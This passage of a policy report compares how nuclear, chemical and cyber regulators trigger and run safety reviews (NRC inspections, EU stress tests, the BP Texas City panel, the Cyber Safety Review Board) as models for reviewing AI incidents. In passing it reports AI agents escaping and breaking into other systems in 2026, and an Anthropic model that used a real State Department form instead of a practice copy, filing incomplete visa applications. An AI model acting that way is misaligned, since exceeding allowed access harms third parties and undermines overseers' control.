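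The argument against it is that nobody has to assess how far the whole plant has fallen behind current standards. Each backfit may fail the cost test individually even if a package of improvements would be worthwhile. Inspectors who see a plant every day can also get used to its faults. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years at a plant with resident inspectors and good official ratings. A ten-year review might have missed it too, so the case does not prove the European method better, but it does show that inspectors who are always on site can still fail to look in the right place.

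Continuous oversight also has to be intensive to replace a periodic review, and the NRC has just made its oversight less intensive. On 25 March 2026 the commission voted for changes that, together with others from 2025 and security changes that are still proposed, would cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* puts the annual total at 2,018 hours before the changes and 1,245 after.

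The NRC justifies the changes by pointing to improvements in the plants' performance since the present system began in 2000. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying they would let the agency and industry "focus on what matters most today". Inspectors' time is limited, and writing up trivial faults can distract them from serious ones. But the plants achieved their good record under the more intensive system, so it is weak evidence that a lighter one will work as well. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low safety significance. Such minor findings might reveal a slow decline in performance.

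The NRC told its staff to assess the cumulative effects of the change by December 2028 and allowed them to readjust inspections if safety performance declines significantly. This is a sensible precaution, but a plant can deteriorate for a long time before its measured performance declines.

### Three levels of investigation

When something goes wrong at an American plant, the NRC can choose among three sizes of investigation. If every triggered review is large, officials and companies will hesitate to start one over a small event. Having smaller options helps with this problem, which the AI rules have hardly addressed.

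| | Special inspection | Augmented inspection team | Incident investigation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | The head of the NRC's regional office | The regional head, after consulting headquarters | The agency's top staff official |
| Who investigates | Mainly regional experts | Regional experts, with outside help as needed | Experts from outside the plant's usual oversight, led by a senior manager |
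| May they have overseen the plant before? | Yes | Yes | As far as possible, no |
| To whom they report | The regional head | The regional head | The agency's top staff official |

The choice starts with a list of warning signs in the NRC's (2023) Management Directive 8.3. They include operation outside the design basis, the loss of a safety function, repeated failures of safety equipment, unexpected interactions between systems, and problems that other plants may share. If an event shows one of these signs, analysts estimate its risk.

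Their main measure is the *conditional core damage probability*: the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core, given the equipment that had failed or was out of service. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid and one of its two emergency generators does not start. The other generator works, and nothing is damaged. Analysts might put the chance of the second generator failing too at 1 in 50, and the chance of the crew then failing to restore cooling in time at 1 in 40. The conditional probability is 1/50 × 1/40 = 1/2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. (These are invented figures, and a real model combines many more sequences.)

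The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) matches the number to a range of responses. Below 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), an event normally needs no additional inspection. At 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), the regional office must involve headquarters. Above 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), the event is in the highest risk band, where the options include the directive's strongest response, an incident investigation team. The ranges for the different responses overlap so that managers can account for uncertainty in the estimate. For events that threaten a large early release of radioactive material, each boundary is ten times lower.

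This method measures how serious a near miss is. The hypothetical plant suffered no harm, but its event scores high enough that headquarters takes part in the decision. Under the EU's AI code, a company instead has to judge, without a score, whether a near miss is "likely to indicate" an unacceptable risk.

AI regulators could not copy the NRC's numerical triggers, because nobody has a comparably tested model of how an AI agent's escape leads to a disaster. Reactor analysts know roughly how often a pump fails, though even they may lack good figures for human error. But the NRC also has triggers that need no calculation, such as an intrusion into a protected area or an event "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood". OpenAI's service outage of early July 2026 might well have met the second of these if anybody had asked why the agents were using the service so heavily.

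On 23 August 2011, five months after Fukushima, an earthquake shook the North Anna plant in Virginia more strongly than its designers had planned for. The plant lost its outside power, and one of its emergency generators later failed. The reactors shut down safely. The NRC sent an augmented inspection team and did not allow a restart until November, after the operator had inspected the plant and shown that the earthquake had caused no significant damage.

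An NRC incident investigation team has 45 days to deliver its final report, unless the top official grants more time. It must consider whether the NRC's own actions before the event were adequate, but it does not decide on violations or on whether the plant may restart. The agency must then respond to every finding, including those it thinks need no action. This last rule would be easy to adopt for AI, and it would create a record of both rejected and accepted advice.

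The team still consists largely of people from the agency whose oversight may have failed. Aviation avoids this problem by separating the NTSB from the FAA. The directive makes some allowance for the problem, since staff can recommend an independent review group to the commission for some accidents.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes for Deploying Reactive Inspection* (2023) examined how staff apply the trigger rules when deciding whether to send a team. As a result, according to an NRC change notice (2023), staff now have seven days to complete the evaluation, and the agency publishes its non-sensitive decisions, including its reasons for not sending a team. The Office also recommended that the NRC periodically check whether its trigger rules work.

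### What earlier reviews had missed at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. It disabled most of the emergency power, and the cores of three reactors melted. Japanese operators had carried out safety reviews about every ten years since the 1990s. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above the height it had prepared for. That finding could have prompted a review outside the ten-year schedule.

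TEPCO considered the calculation unproven and asked civil engineers to study the method. It reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. In 2012, an investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament concluded that both the regulator and TEPCO had known improvements were needed and had put them off. TEPCO's scientific doubts were reasonable enough, but it could have protected its emergency generators while the study continued. Fixed reviews and new information do not help much if the operator can wait for certainty without the regulator objecting.

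### How governments responded

| Date | European Union | United States | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Heads of government ask for "stress tests" | The NRC orders a 90-day review | |
| July 2011 | Operators are assessing their plants | The task force reports | |
| October–December 2011 | Operators, then national regulators, deliver reports | The NRC sets priorities | |
| March–April 2012 | Peer reviewers finish their work | The NRC issues three orders | |
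| August 2012 | | | Countries hold an extraordinary meeting |
| October 2012 | The Commission presents its conclusions | | |
| July 2014 | The Council adopts a new directive | | |
| February 2015 | | | Countries adopt the Vienna Declaration |

### The EU stress tests

The tests assessed how a plant would cope with events worse than its designers had assumed. They covered earthquakes, floods and other natural hazards, the loss of electrical power and cooling, and the management of a severe accident. Operators had to find out how much safety margin each plant had and where its "cliff edges" were, the points at which a slightly higher flood or a slightly longer power cut would make the situation much worse.

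The stress tests had three stages, according to EUbusiness. The operators assessed their own plants and proposed improvements. National regulators reviewed these assessments and added requirements. Experts from other countries, including some without nuclear power, then reviewed the national reports to see whether anybody had overlooked an important problem. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) calls this last stage, which covered over 140 reactors, the first multilateral exercise of its kind.

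The 15 EU countries with nuclear plants took part in the stress tests, along with Switzerland and Ukraine. Operators had until 31 October 2011 to submit their reports, and regulators had until 31 December. The peer review involved 80 reviewers from 24 nations, according to *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012) by the European Commission and ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators. NucNet's *Final Stress Test Report Highlights Four Main Areas For Improvement* reports that teams of eight visited each country for several days. The peer reviewers' report came 13 months after EU leaders requested the tests.

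The results gave no reason to close plants at once. The European Commission's *Communication on the comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests")* (2012) found generally high standards, but almost every plant needed improvements. Many needed better instruments to detect earthquakes, and some had no filtered vents to relieve pressure in the reactor building without releasing most of the radioactive material. The Commission estimated the total cost of improvements at €10 billion to €25 billion. The regulators also urged countries to re-evaluate natural hazards "at least every ten years", according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*.

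### Were the stress tests too narrow?

Critics objected to the tests' scope, speed and independence. Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) argued that operators and reviewers had rushed, and that the tests had reduced pressure to address issues of major concern to independent experts, including ageing. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a separate group examined whether plants could resist an attack, but the public report left out its conclusions.

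The regulators can reasonably argue that a full review would have taken years, while the dangers exposed at Fukushima were urgent. The ten-year reviews already covered ageing, and a public list of weak points would help an attacker. But a fire or a cracked pipe can make a flood more dangerous, so a narrow test may overestimate the safety margin in an old plant. Officials also gave the tests a name that suggested an assessment of overall safety, which the tests were not designed to provide.

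Wenisch and Becker (2012) made a more basic complaint in *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, a study for Greenpeace. According to a summary published by WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, they said that the tests had no criteria for passing or failing and that the people who ran and checked them were not impartial. Without a pass mark, no result could automatically close a plant. The operators also supplied the first assessment of their own plants, much as OpenAI supplied the data for the investigation of its own breach.

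Leaving out a pass mark makes some sense, because plants face different hazards and an operator that risks closure has good reason to report the largest safety margin it can defend. Asking openly where a plant would fail may get a more honest answer. The complaint about impartiality is stronger for the first stage than for the third, in which reviewers came from 24 countries. But most reviewers started from documents, so a wrong figure in an operator's report could pass through all three stages. The EU's energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since he announced extra plant visits, saying that "soundness is more important than timing".

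Follow-up was slower than the tests. Countries wrote action plans by the end of 2012, and regulators reviewed one another's progress in 2013 and 2015. France, for example, required an additional emergency generator at every reactor, built to survive extreme events. The regulator later extended the deadline from the end of 2018 to the end of 2020 for most reactors. A large generator in its own protected building takes time to design and build, and France had set up a rapid response force with mobile equipment in the meantime. Quick temporary safeguards like this are a good response to delay, as long as they are not used to justify more of it.

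### The American task force

The NRC gave six of its own senior staff, the Near-Term Task Force, 90 days to decide whether American rules needed to change. In July 2011 the task force reported that plants could continue to operate without imminent risk, and made 12 main recommendations. It also criticized the NRC's rules for extreme accidents as a "patchwork" that had grown up case by case.

On 12 March 2012, a year and a day after the tsunami, the NRC issued three orders. All plants had to obtain equipment and plans that could keep the fuel cool after a prolonged loss of power, and install reliable instruments to show the water level in the pools that hold used fuel. Reactors with containment designs like those at Fukushima also had to install stronger vents. The NRC treated the cooling equipment and the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that their benefits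 exceeded their costs. The NRC also told every operator to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards with current methods.

The NRC's orders were much more definite than anything in the European peer review, which could only make recommendations. But the American review was less open to outsiders, because NRC staff reviewed the NRC's own rules and the commissioners chose what to adopt. The commissioners rejected the task force's proposal to replace the patchwork of rules with a new overall structure.

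The task force also wanted operators to confirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. The NRC instead decided in 2017 that its staff would continuously monitor new information about natural hazards, in keeping with the longstanding American objection to periodic review. Continuous monitoring can help the agency respond faster if scientists revise an estimate, but it makes the agency responsible for noticing the change, whereas a ten-year duty would have made the operator responsible.

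In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a permanent rule that turned much of the 2012 equipment order into general requirements. They removed a draft requirement that the equipment withstand newly calculated hazards that were worse than the plant's original design basis. The majority thought the agency could handle the remaining cases plant by plant and lacked a sufficient basis for a general requirement. The two dissenters argued that this discarded a central lesson of Fukushima. Their objection is hard to dismiss, since a backup generator is of little use if it floods along with the main one, but many plants had already protected their equipment.

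### The extraordinary meeting

Almost all countries with nuclear power belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty under which governments report on their safety measures every three years and question one another about the reports. The treaty relies on persuasion and has no penalties. After Fukushima, its members held an extraordinary meeting in Vienna in August 2012 instead of waiting for the next regular review, and agreed on more demanding guidance for national reports and reviews.

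Switzerland went further and proposed amending the treaty to require that existing plants be improved towards the standard for new ones. The members could not agree on this, so in February 2015 they adopted the Vienna Declaration, which contains similar principles but is not legally binding. An earlier meeting had produced a political commitment within 18 months of the accident, while the attempt to change the law took another two and a half years and failed. Europe wrote comparable principles into binding law in 2014, which was easier because fewer governments had to agree.

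### Peer review becomes law

Article 8e of the 2014 directive contains three separate duties:

1. At least every ten years, each country assesses its own nuclear safety rules and regulator, and invites an international peer review of the relevant parts.
2. At least every six years, countries assess their plants on one common technical topic and invite all the others to review the results.
3. After an accident that would require emergency or protective measures outside the site, the country concerned invites an international peer review "without undue delay".

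The six-year reviews were "largely inspired" by the stress tests, according to EUbusiness, but each covers one subject in more depth. The first, in 2017–2018, examined ageing in power plants and research reactors, according to Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community. Critics had complained that ageing was one of the main omissions from the stress tests, which began six years before this review. The second review, on fire protection, began in 2023.

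The first duty is unusual because it sets a schedule for reviewing the regulator as well. The US states' AI laws require developers to review their frameworks every year, but do not require anyone to review the offices that receive the incident reports. Even in Europe, the AI Office has promised to review only the text of the code, not its own performance.

The third duty joins a fixed trigger to an outside review, which is roughly what the AI rules lack. Officials would find it difficult to deny that an accident required evacuation or sheltering. But the threshold is so high that an event like the one at Davis-Besse, which came close to a serious accident but harmed nobody, would not reach it. The directive also does not say how many days may pass before the review starts, who should carry it out, or when it must be finished. Nor does it specify what the government must do with the findings,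 whereas the six-year reviews require follow-up measures and published reports.

Peer reviewers are tempted to be polite because they will be reviewed in turn. The directive's recitals say that "reciprocal trust should prevail" and that the summary report should not rank plants. There is a case for this restraint, because governments might refuse to disclose weaknesses if others used them to embarrass the industry, but it also makes it easier for a country with poor plants to avoid scrutiny. Reviewers from countries without nuclear power, some of which oppose it, help to counter this politeness. They still know less about any given plant than the regulator whose work they are checking, and they depend on that regulator to show them where to look.

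## Five-year safety reports at chemical plants, and the review BP was urged to commission

The rules for chemical plants are the closest legal parallel to the rules for AI safety frameworks. In Europe, the operator of a dangerous plant explains in writing how it prevents major accidents, and a public authority examines the document. American authorities examine less in advance, but a small US board investigates chemical accidents. In 2005 that board persuaded the oil company BP to let outsiders review how it managed safety at five refineries.

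### The European safety report

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) is usually called Seveso III, after an Italian town that a factory contaminated with toxic dioxin in 1976. It applies most strictly to "upper-tier" establishments, the sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances. Their operators must demonstrate in a safety report that they have:

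- put an accident prevention policy and a safety management system into effect
- identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit the harm
- allowed for adequate safety and reliability in the plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance
- drawn up emergency plans for the site

A chemical operator therefore has to show the authority that its measures are good enough, whereas California's SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach.

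Under Article 10, the operator must review the report at least every five years and after any major accident at its site, and update it where necessary. At any other time, the operator can start a review or the authority can request one, if new facts or new knowledge about safety justify it. That knowledge can come from accidents elsewhere or, "as far as possible", from near misses. Britain kept the same main triggers after leaving the EU, in a regulation headed *Review of safety reports*.

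A chemical plant operator must review its safety report after a major accident, though it may conclude that the report needs no changes. Under the EU's AI code, the developer judges whether an incident warrants a review.

The authority's right to request a review would also be useful for AI, because Measure 1.3 of the code does not expressly allow the AI Office to request a framework assessment.

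Operators must also review the report before modifying a plant in a way that could significantly affect the danger of a major accident. An equivalent rule for AI would have required Tarn, the invented developer, to review its framework before giving its model new network tools.

After examining a report, the authority must send the operator its conclusions. It must prohibit the use of a plant, or part of one, if the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient. It also normally inspects upper-tier sites every year, which gives it information between the five-year reports.

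The directive and the AI code share a weakness in that neither sets a fixed deadline for starting or finishing a triggered review. Under the directive, the operator must send the updated parts of its report "without delay", but only once it has updated them, so an operator that reviews its report and changes nothing has no updated text to send. The authority has a "reasonable period" to respond.

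A five-year deadline can also lead operators to rewrite long documents without thinking much about them. In France, operators instead answer 11 set points in a review notice, which helps establish whether the report needs revising. This saves work, but operators have to answer honestly, and one that wants to avoid a revision has a reason to find that little has changed.

### The American rules

Two federal agencies regulate accident prevention at American chemical plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding public and the environment.

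OSHA's process safety standard requires an employer to analyse the hazards of each covered process, and to have a team update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. The employer must also investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of dangerous chemicals, starting as soon as possible and no later than 48 hours after the incident. The investigators report on the contributing factors, and the employer must resolve their recommendations and document what it did.

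The EPA requires a risk management plan, which the company must also update at least every five years. After an accident that meets the EPA's reporting criteria, the company normally has six months to add information about the accident to the plan.

| | Seveso III | OSHA standard | EPA rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Safety report | Hazard analysis | Risk management plan |
| Fixed review | Every five years | Every five years | Every five years |
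| After an accident | Review the report and update it if necessary | Begin an investigation within 48 hours | Add accident information, normally within six months |
| Near misses | Can justify a review | Same duty to investigate, if a catastrophe was reasonably possible | No correction required |
| Who receives the document | The authority, which examines it | The company keeps it, and inspectors can ask for it | The EPA |

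The 48-hour rule sets a fixed deadline for starting an investigation after a near miss, which the EU's AI code lacks. The rule is not very burdensome, because once the company has started, it can take as long as it needs to find the cause. However, the company does not have to send OSHA the results. The EPA does learn about accidents through the corrected plan, but a company can add the casualties and the cause without reconsidering the rest of the plan.

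In 2024 the EPA went further and adopted a rule under which, after a reportable accident, a company would have to carry out a root cause analysis and have an outside auditor check its compliance. Companies had until May 2027 to comply, but in March 2025 the agency announced it would reconsider the rule.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in 1990. The board began work in 1998 and investigates chemical releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Like the NTSB in aviation, it cannot fine or regulate anyone. Nobody may use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, according to CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

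Companies must report serious releases to the CSB within eight hours. The CSB can enter the site and subpoena witnesses and documents. OSHA and the EPA must respond to its recommendations in writing within 180 days, while the Department of Transportation has 90 days to respond to the NTSB. Companies do not have to respond to the CSB, though TribLive reports that they tend to adopt its guidance.

The board has five seats. The president appoints members to fixed five-year terms with the Senate's consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) points out that a president cannot abolish the board alone because it exists by statute. A president can ask Congress to stop funding it, however, and President Trump has done so six times since 2017.

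Congress has refused each time so far. In January 2026 it provided $14 million for the fiscal year that ended in September, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Safety+Health reports that a House subcommittee approved about $8.2 million for the following year, a cut of more than 41 per cent. The House had proposed the same amount the year before, when Congress ended up providing $14 million, so the subcommittee's vote did not determine the CSB's final funding.

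The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, has lobbied to keep the board, which makes sense because companies can learn from other companies' accidents. After a chemical disaster in Longview, Washington, Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez also defended the board's budget, according to OPB's *Longview chemical disaster* (2026). Still, an agency with just over 40 employees that has to defend its existence every year will struggle to keep experienced investigators, even if it always survives.

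### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were starting up a distillation tower that normally held less than 10 feet (3 metres) of liquid. They filled it with at least 120 feet. A level sensor and key alarms failed to warn them. When the pressure rose, relief valves opened and sent flammable liquid to a vent stack from the 1950s that had no flare to burn it off. The liquid overflowed and a cloud of vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. All those killed were in or around contractors' trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the unit for convenience.

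Managers had known about the faulty level sensor and had put off the repair until after the start-up. CSB (2005) also found that most of the tower's 17 start-ups since April 2000 had involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, and that BP had not investigated them as near misses. OSHA's standard had been in force for over a decade, but its 48-hour deadline did not help because the refinery treated such start-ups as normal.

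### The urgent recommendation

The CSB expected its investigation to last until the following year, but the refinery kept having accidents. It had already had two fatal incidents in 2004. After the explosion, it had a large hydrogen fire in July 2005 and another serious incident on 10 August. A week later, the board issued the first urgent recommendation in its history. Its chairman, Carolyn Merritt, told reporters that the recommendation "could not wait" for the full investigation, according to Associated Press' *Chemical Safety Board Urges BP to Review Safety at Refineries* (2005).

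The CSB asked BP's board of directors to commission an independent panel to review the company's safety culture and its oversight of safety at its five US refineries. In its published terms, the CSB said the panel should have an outside chair, employee representatives, and experts from other dangerous industries. The panel should also have full access to data, records and staff, and publish its report within 12 months.

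The CSB could not force BP to commission the review, but BP agreed the same day. Refusing would have been hard to explain, because 15 people had died, regulators and lawyers were already examining the company, and the request was public. METR and Redwood Research had no similar public terms to support them when they negotiated with OpenAI in 2026.

The recommendation also kept the panel's work separate from the CSB's. The CSB continued to investigate the causes of the explosion, using its own legal powers, while the panel examined how BP managed safety. If BP had obstructed the panel, the CSB's investigation would still have continued.

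### Who sat on the panel, and what they could see

BP announced the panel in October 2005. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it. The other ten members included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors, a union official who monitored refinery safety, a former CSB board member, a professor of system safety, and retired executives from DuPont and ConocoPhillips.

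BP's chief executive appointed the panel's members and judged whether they had conflicts of interest, an obvious weakness. The panel's charter partly offset this. Only the panel could remove a member, and it had to publish any important conflicts. BP could point out factual errors in the report, but the panel controlled the text.

According to *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007), the panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents. They visited every refinery and held a public meeting near each one. Outside engineers compared the refineries' practices with regulations, industry standards and BP's own rules. At Texas City, BP asked the panel to rely mainly on an audit already required by a settlement with OSHA. The panel agreed, on condition that its own experts could observe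 the audit and do extra work.

The panel also surveyed the workforce anonymously, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors responded. They gave their views on 65 statements about matters such as whether workers bothered to report minor incidents. The questionnaire was new, so the panel could compare the five refineries with one another but not with other companies' refineries. An outside reviewer could survey an AI company's staff in the same way at little cost.

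BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers, but no company or union representative attended those with hourly workers. Nobody testified under oath. BP withheld legally privileged documents, certain emails and a few documents it considered sensitive, and nobody ran a forensic search of its email. The panel believed BP had acted in good faith, but could not have forced the company to hand anything over.

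The engineers found one immediate danger, at the refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Some of its relief valves sat above rupture disks, thin plates meant to burst when the pressure gets too high. Pressure trapped between a disk and its valve can stop the disk from bursting in time. Operators had recorded such pressure at seven of eight places on one tower in every quarterly log for two years. No one recognised the readings as a hazard until the engineers pointed it out, and BP then fixed the problem quickly.

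### What the panel found

The panel reported in January 2007, about five months later than the CSB had wanted, and found material deficiencies at all five refineries. Its most important finding was that BP had confused personal safety with process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are much rarer and can kill many people at once. BP had judged both mainly by its injury rate, which was improving, and this gave it false confidence about explosions.

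AI companies could make a similar mistake. A developer might count how often its chatbot gives customers dangerous answers, see the number fall, and conclude that its agents are also safe in internal tests.

BP already had many reviews, but its auditors mostly checked whether the required systems existed, not whether they worked. The same faults kept appearing in audits, which suggested that the refineries were not fixing the causes. Reports to senior management combined the refineries' figures, which could hide problems at a single refinery. BP had also failed to fully apply the lessons of accidents in 2000 at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland.

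The panel wrote that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety. BP generally could not supply separate budgets for process safety, which must have made the question harder to answer. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported instead that the panel had found no evidence that BP deliberately saved money on safety.

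The CSB went further than the panel, finding that BP had cut the budget despite serious safety problems at Texas City. The cuts affected training, fire drills and safety meetings, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The panel's charter barred it from assigning blame, which probably made people more willing to talk but left the budget cuts largely for the CSB to examine.

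### Recommendations and follow-up

The panel made ten recommendations. It wanted BP to introduce better measures of process safety within six months, use outside auditors periodically, and make a significant part of managers' pay depend on process safety. It also wanted BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years and publish the monitor's annual reports. BP's chief executive, John Browne, accepted the recommendations but gave no timetable, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*.

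*Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible. On 9 March 2007, less than two months after the report came out, the CSB closed its urgent recommendation as successfully completed, because BP had commissioned the review it asked for. Making sure BP followed the panel's advice was a separate task, mainly for BP's board and the monitor.

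BP chose L. Duane Wilson, a panel member, as the monitor. He knew the refineries and what the panel had meant, so he could start quickly. But he now worked for the company he had just reviewed, and BP's board was free to ignore him.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion* describes voluntary audits at many other oil companies, based on the recommendations of the panel and the CSB. In response to the CSB, the industry also wrote new standards on trailers, worker fatigue and process safety metrics.

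The government was slower to act. The CSB had asked OSHA to require companies to assess the safety effects of budget cuts, staff reductions and reorganisations before making them. In March 2025, 20 years after the explosion, this was the only one of the CSB's 26 Texas City recommendations still open. OSHA had to reply to the recommendation but was free to reject it.

### What happened at BP afterwards

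In October 2009, OSHA proposed fining BP $87.4 million. It alleged that BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City as promised in the 2005 settlement, and had committed hundreds of new violations. BP disputed this, but in 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards. The monitor was already in his third year when OSHA proposed the fines, so a regulator that could inspect and punish was still necessary.

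On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day's work through injury. The panel had warned BP three years earlier about relying on injury rates, but its charter covered only the US refineries. The panel had also urged other companies to apply its findings, so BP could have applied them to its drilling business.

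The accident most closely connected to the panel's work happened on 20 September 2022 at the refinery near Toledo, Ohio, one of the five the panel had reviewed. A vessel that should have contained only gas filled with naphtha, a flammable liquid. Two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened the vessel to drain it, possibly believing the liquid was mostly water. The vapour caught fire and killed both. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024) describes more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, far too many for the operators to handle.

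Naphtha had begun to fill the same vessel in 2019. BP investigated that incident and identified warning signs of a catastrophe, but did not assign anyone to keep naphtha out of the vessel. The CSB also found similarities with the overfilled tower at Texas City. The panel had criticised BP in 2007 for failing to follow up on investigations, and BP repeated the failure at Toledo 12 years later.

Despite these accidents, the panel may have made BP's refineries safer. Nobody knows how many accidents they would have had without it, and the Toledo fire was the deadliest at a BP-operated US refinery in the 17 years since 2005. But the monitor's five-year term had ended a decade before the fire. The panel had predicted that the work would become harder as memories of Texas City faded, yet its recommendations did not require BP to bring outsiders back for another full review.

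BP sold its share of the Toledo refinery in February 2023. When the CSB published its report the following year, it addressed its recommendations for the site to the new owner and made none to BP.

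## Review boards for software and AI

From 2022 to early 2025, a US government board reviewed major cyber incidents and published its findings. A new administration then dismissed its members. When AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026, no federal agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate. The federal government has since issued voluntary guidance and started designing a reporting process, and researchers and members of Congress have proposed new boards.

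### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into several federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with 15 part-time members, including senior officials from agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, and employees of companies including Google, Microsoft and Verizon.

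The mixed membership gave the board current technical expertise that the government would have struggled to hire, but it also meant that members might have to judge a competitor. The board's usual deputy chair, a Google executive, did not serve as deputy chair for the review of Microsoft.

The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to hand over documents and answer questions. In 2023 the department asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. The board also did not control its own agenda, because the President or the Secretary of Homeland Security decided when to convene it. Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, which had led to its creation, but officials gave it a newer case instead, and it never reviewed SolarWinds.

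### Log4j, Lapsus$ and Microsoft

The first report, in July 2022, concerned Log4j, free software that many programs use to record their activity. A flaw in it let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, partly because many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j.

In August 2023 the board reported on Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into dozens of well-defended companies. The hackers used cheap methods such as taking over an employee's phone number to intercept login codes. The board urged companies to stop relying on codes sent by text message.

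The third report, published in April 2024, was the most critical. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the Secretary of Commerce. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it in 2021. Because of a second flaw, the key also worked for government and business email accounts. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that it had paid extra for.

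The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Nobody had established how the hackers got the key. The board also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation, later realised it had no good evidence for it, and corrected the public account only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

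Microsoft's president told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board had begun with one intrusion and gone on to judge how the company was run. OpenAI's terms did not allow METR and Redwood Research to do the same in 2026. The board did not need a subpoena, but Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government and had good reason to cooperate, so the case does not show that other companies would.

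### Dismissed during the fourth review

In January 2025 the board was examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American telephone companies. On the first day of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, to eliminate what it called the misuse of resources. The Salt Typhoon review stopped without a report, and the board appears to have had no members since.

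An incoming administration may reasonably want its own advisers, but this one could have appointed them to the board and continued the review. The members were easy to dismiss because the board existed under an executive order. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board by statute, and it still operates after six presidential requests to stop funding it.

### What Washington asked for in October 2026

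President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Its first test involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

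The force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but the article mentions no way of checking compliance and no penalty. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the force gave the job of working out how companies should report incidents to Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War. His department buys AI from some of the companies that would report to him.

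Clayton said on 17 October that the White House AI task force was considering mandatory reporting. The task force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to submit its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that independent auditors could report to companies' boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

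### Control incidents and near-misses

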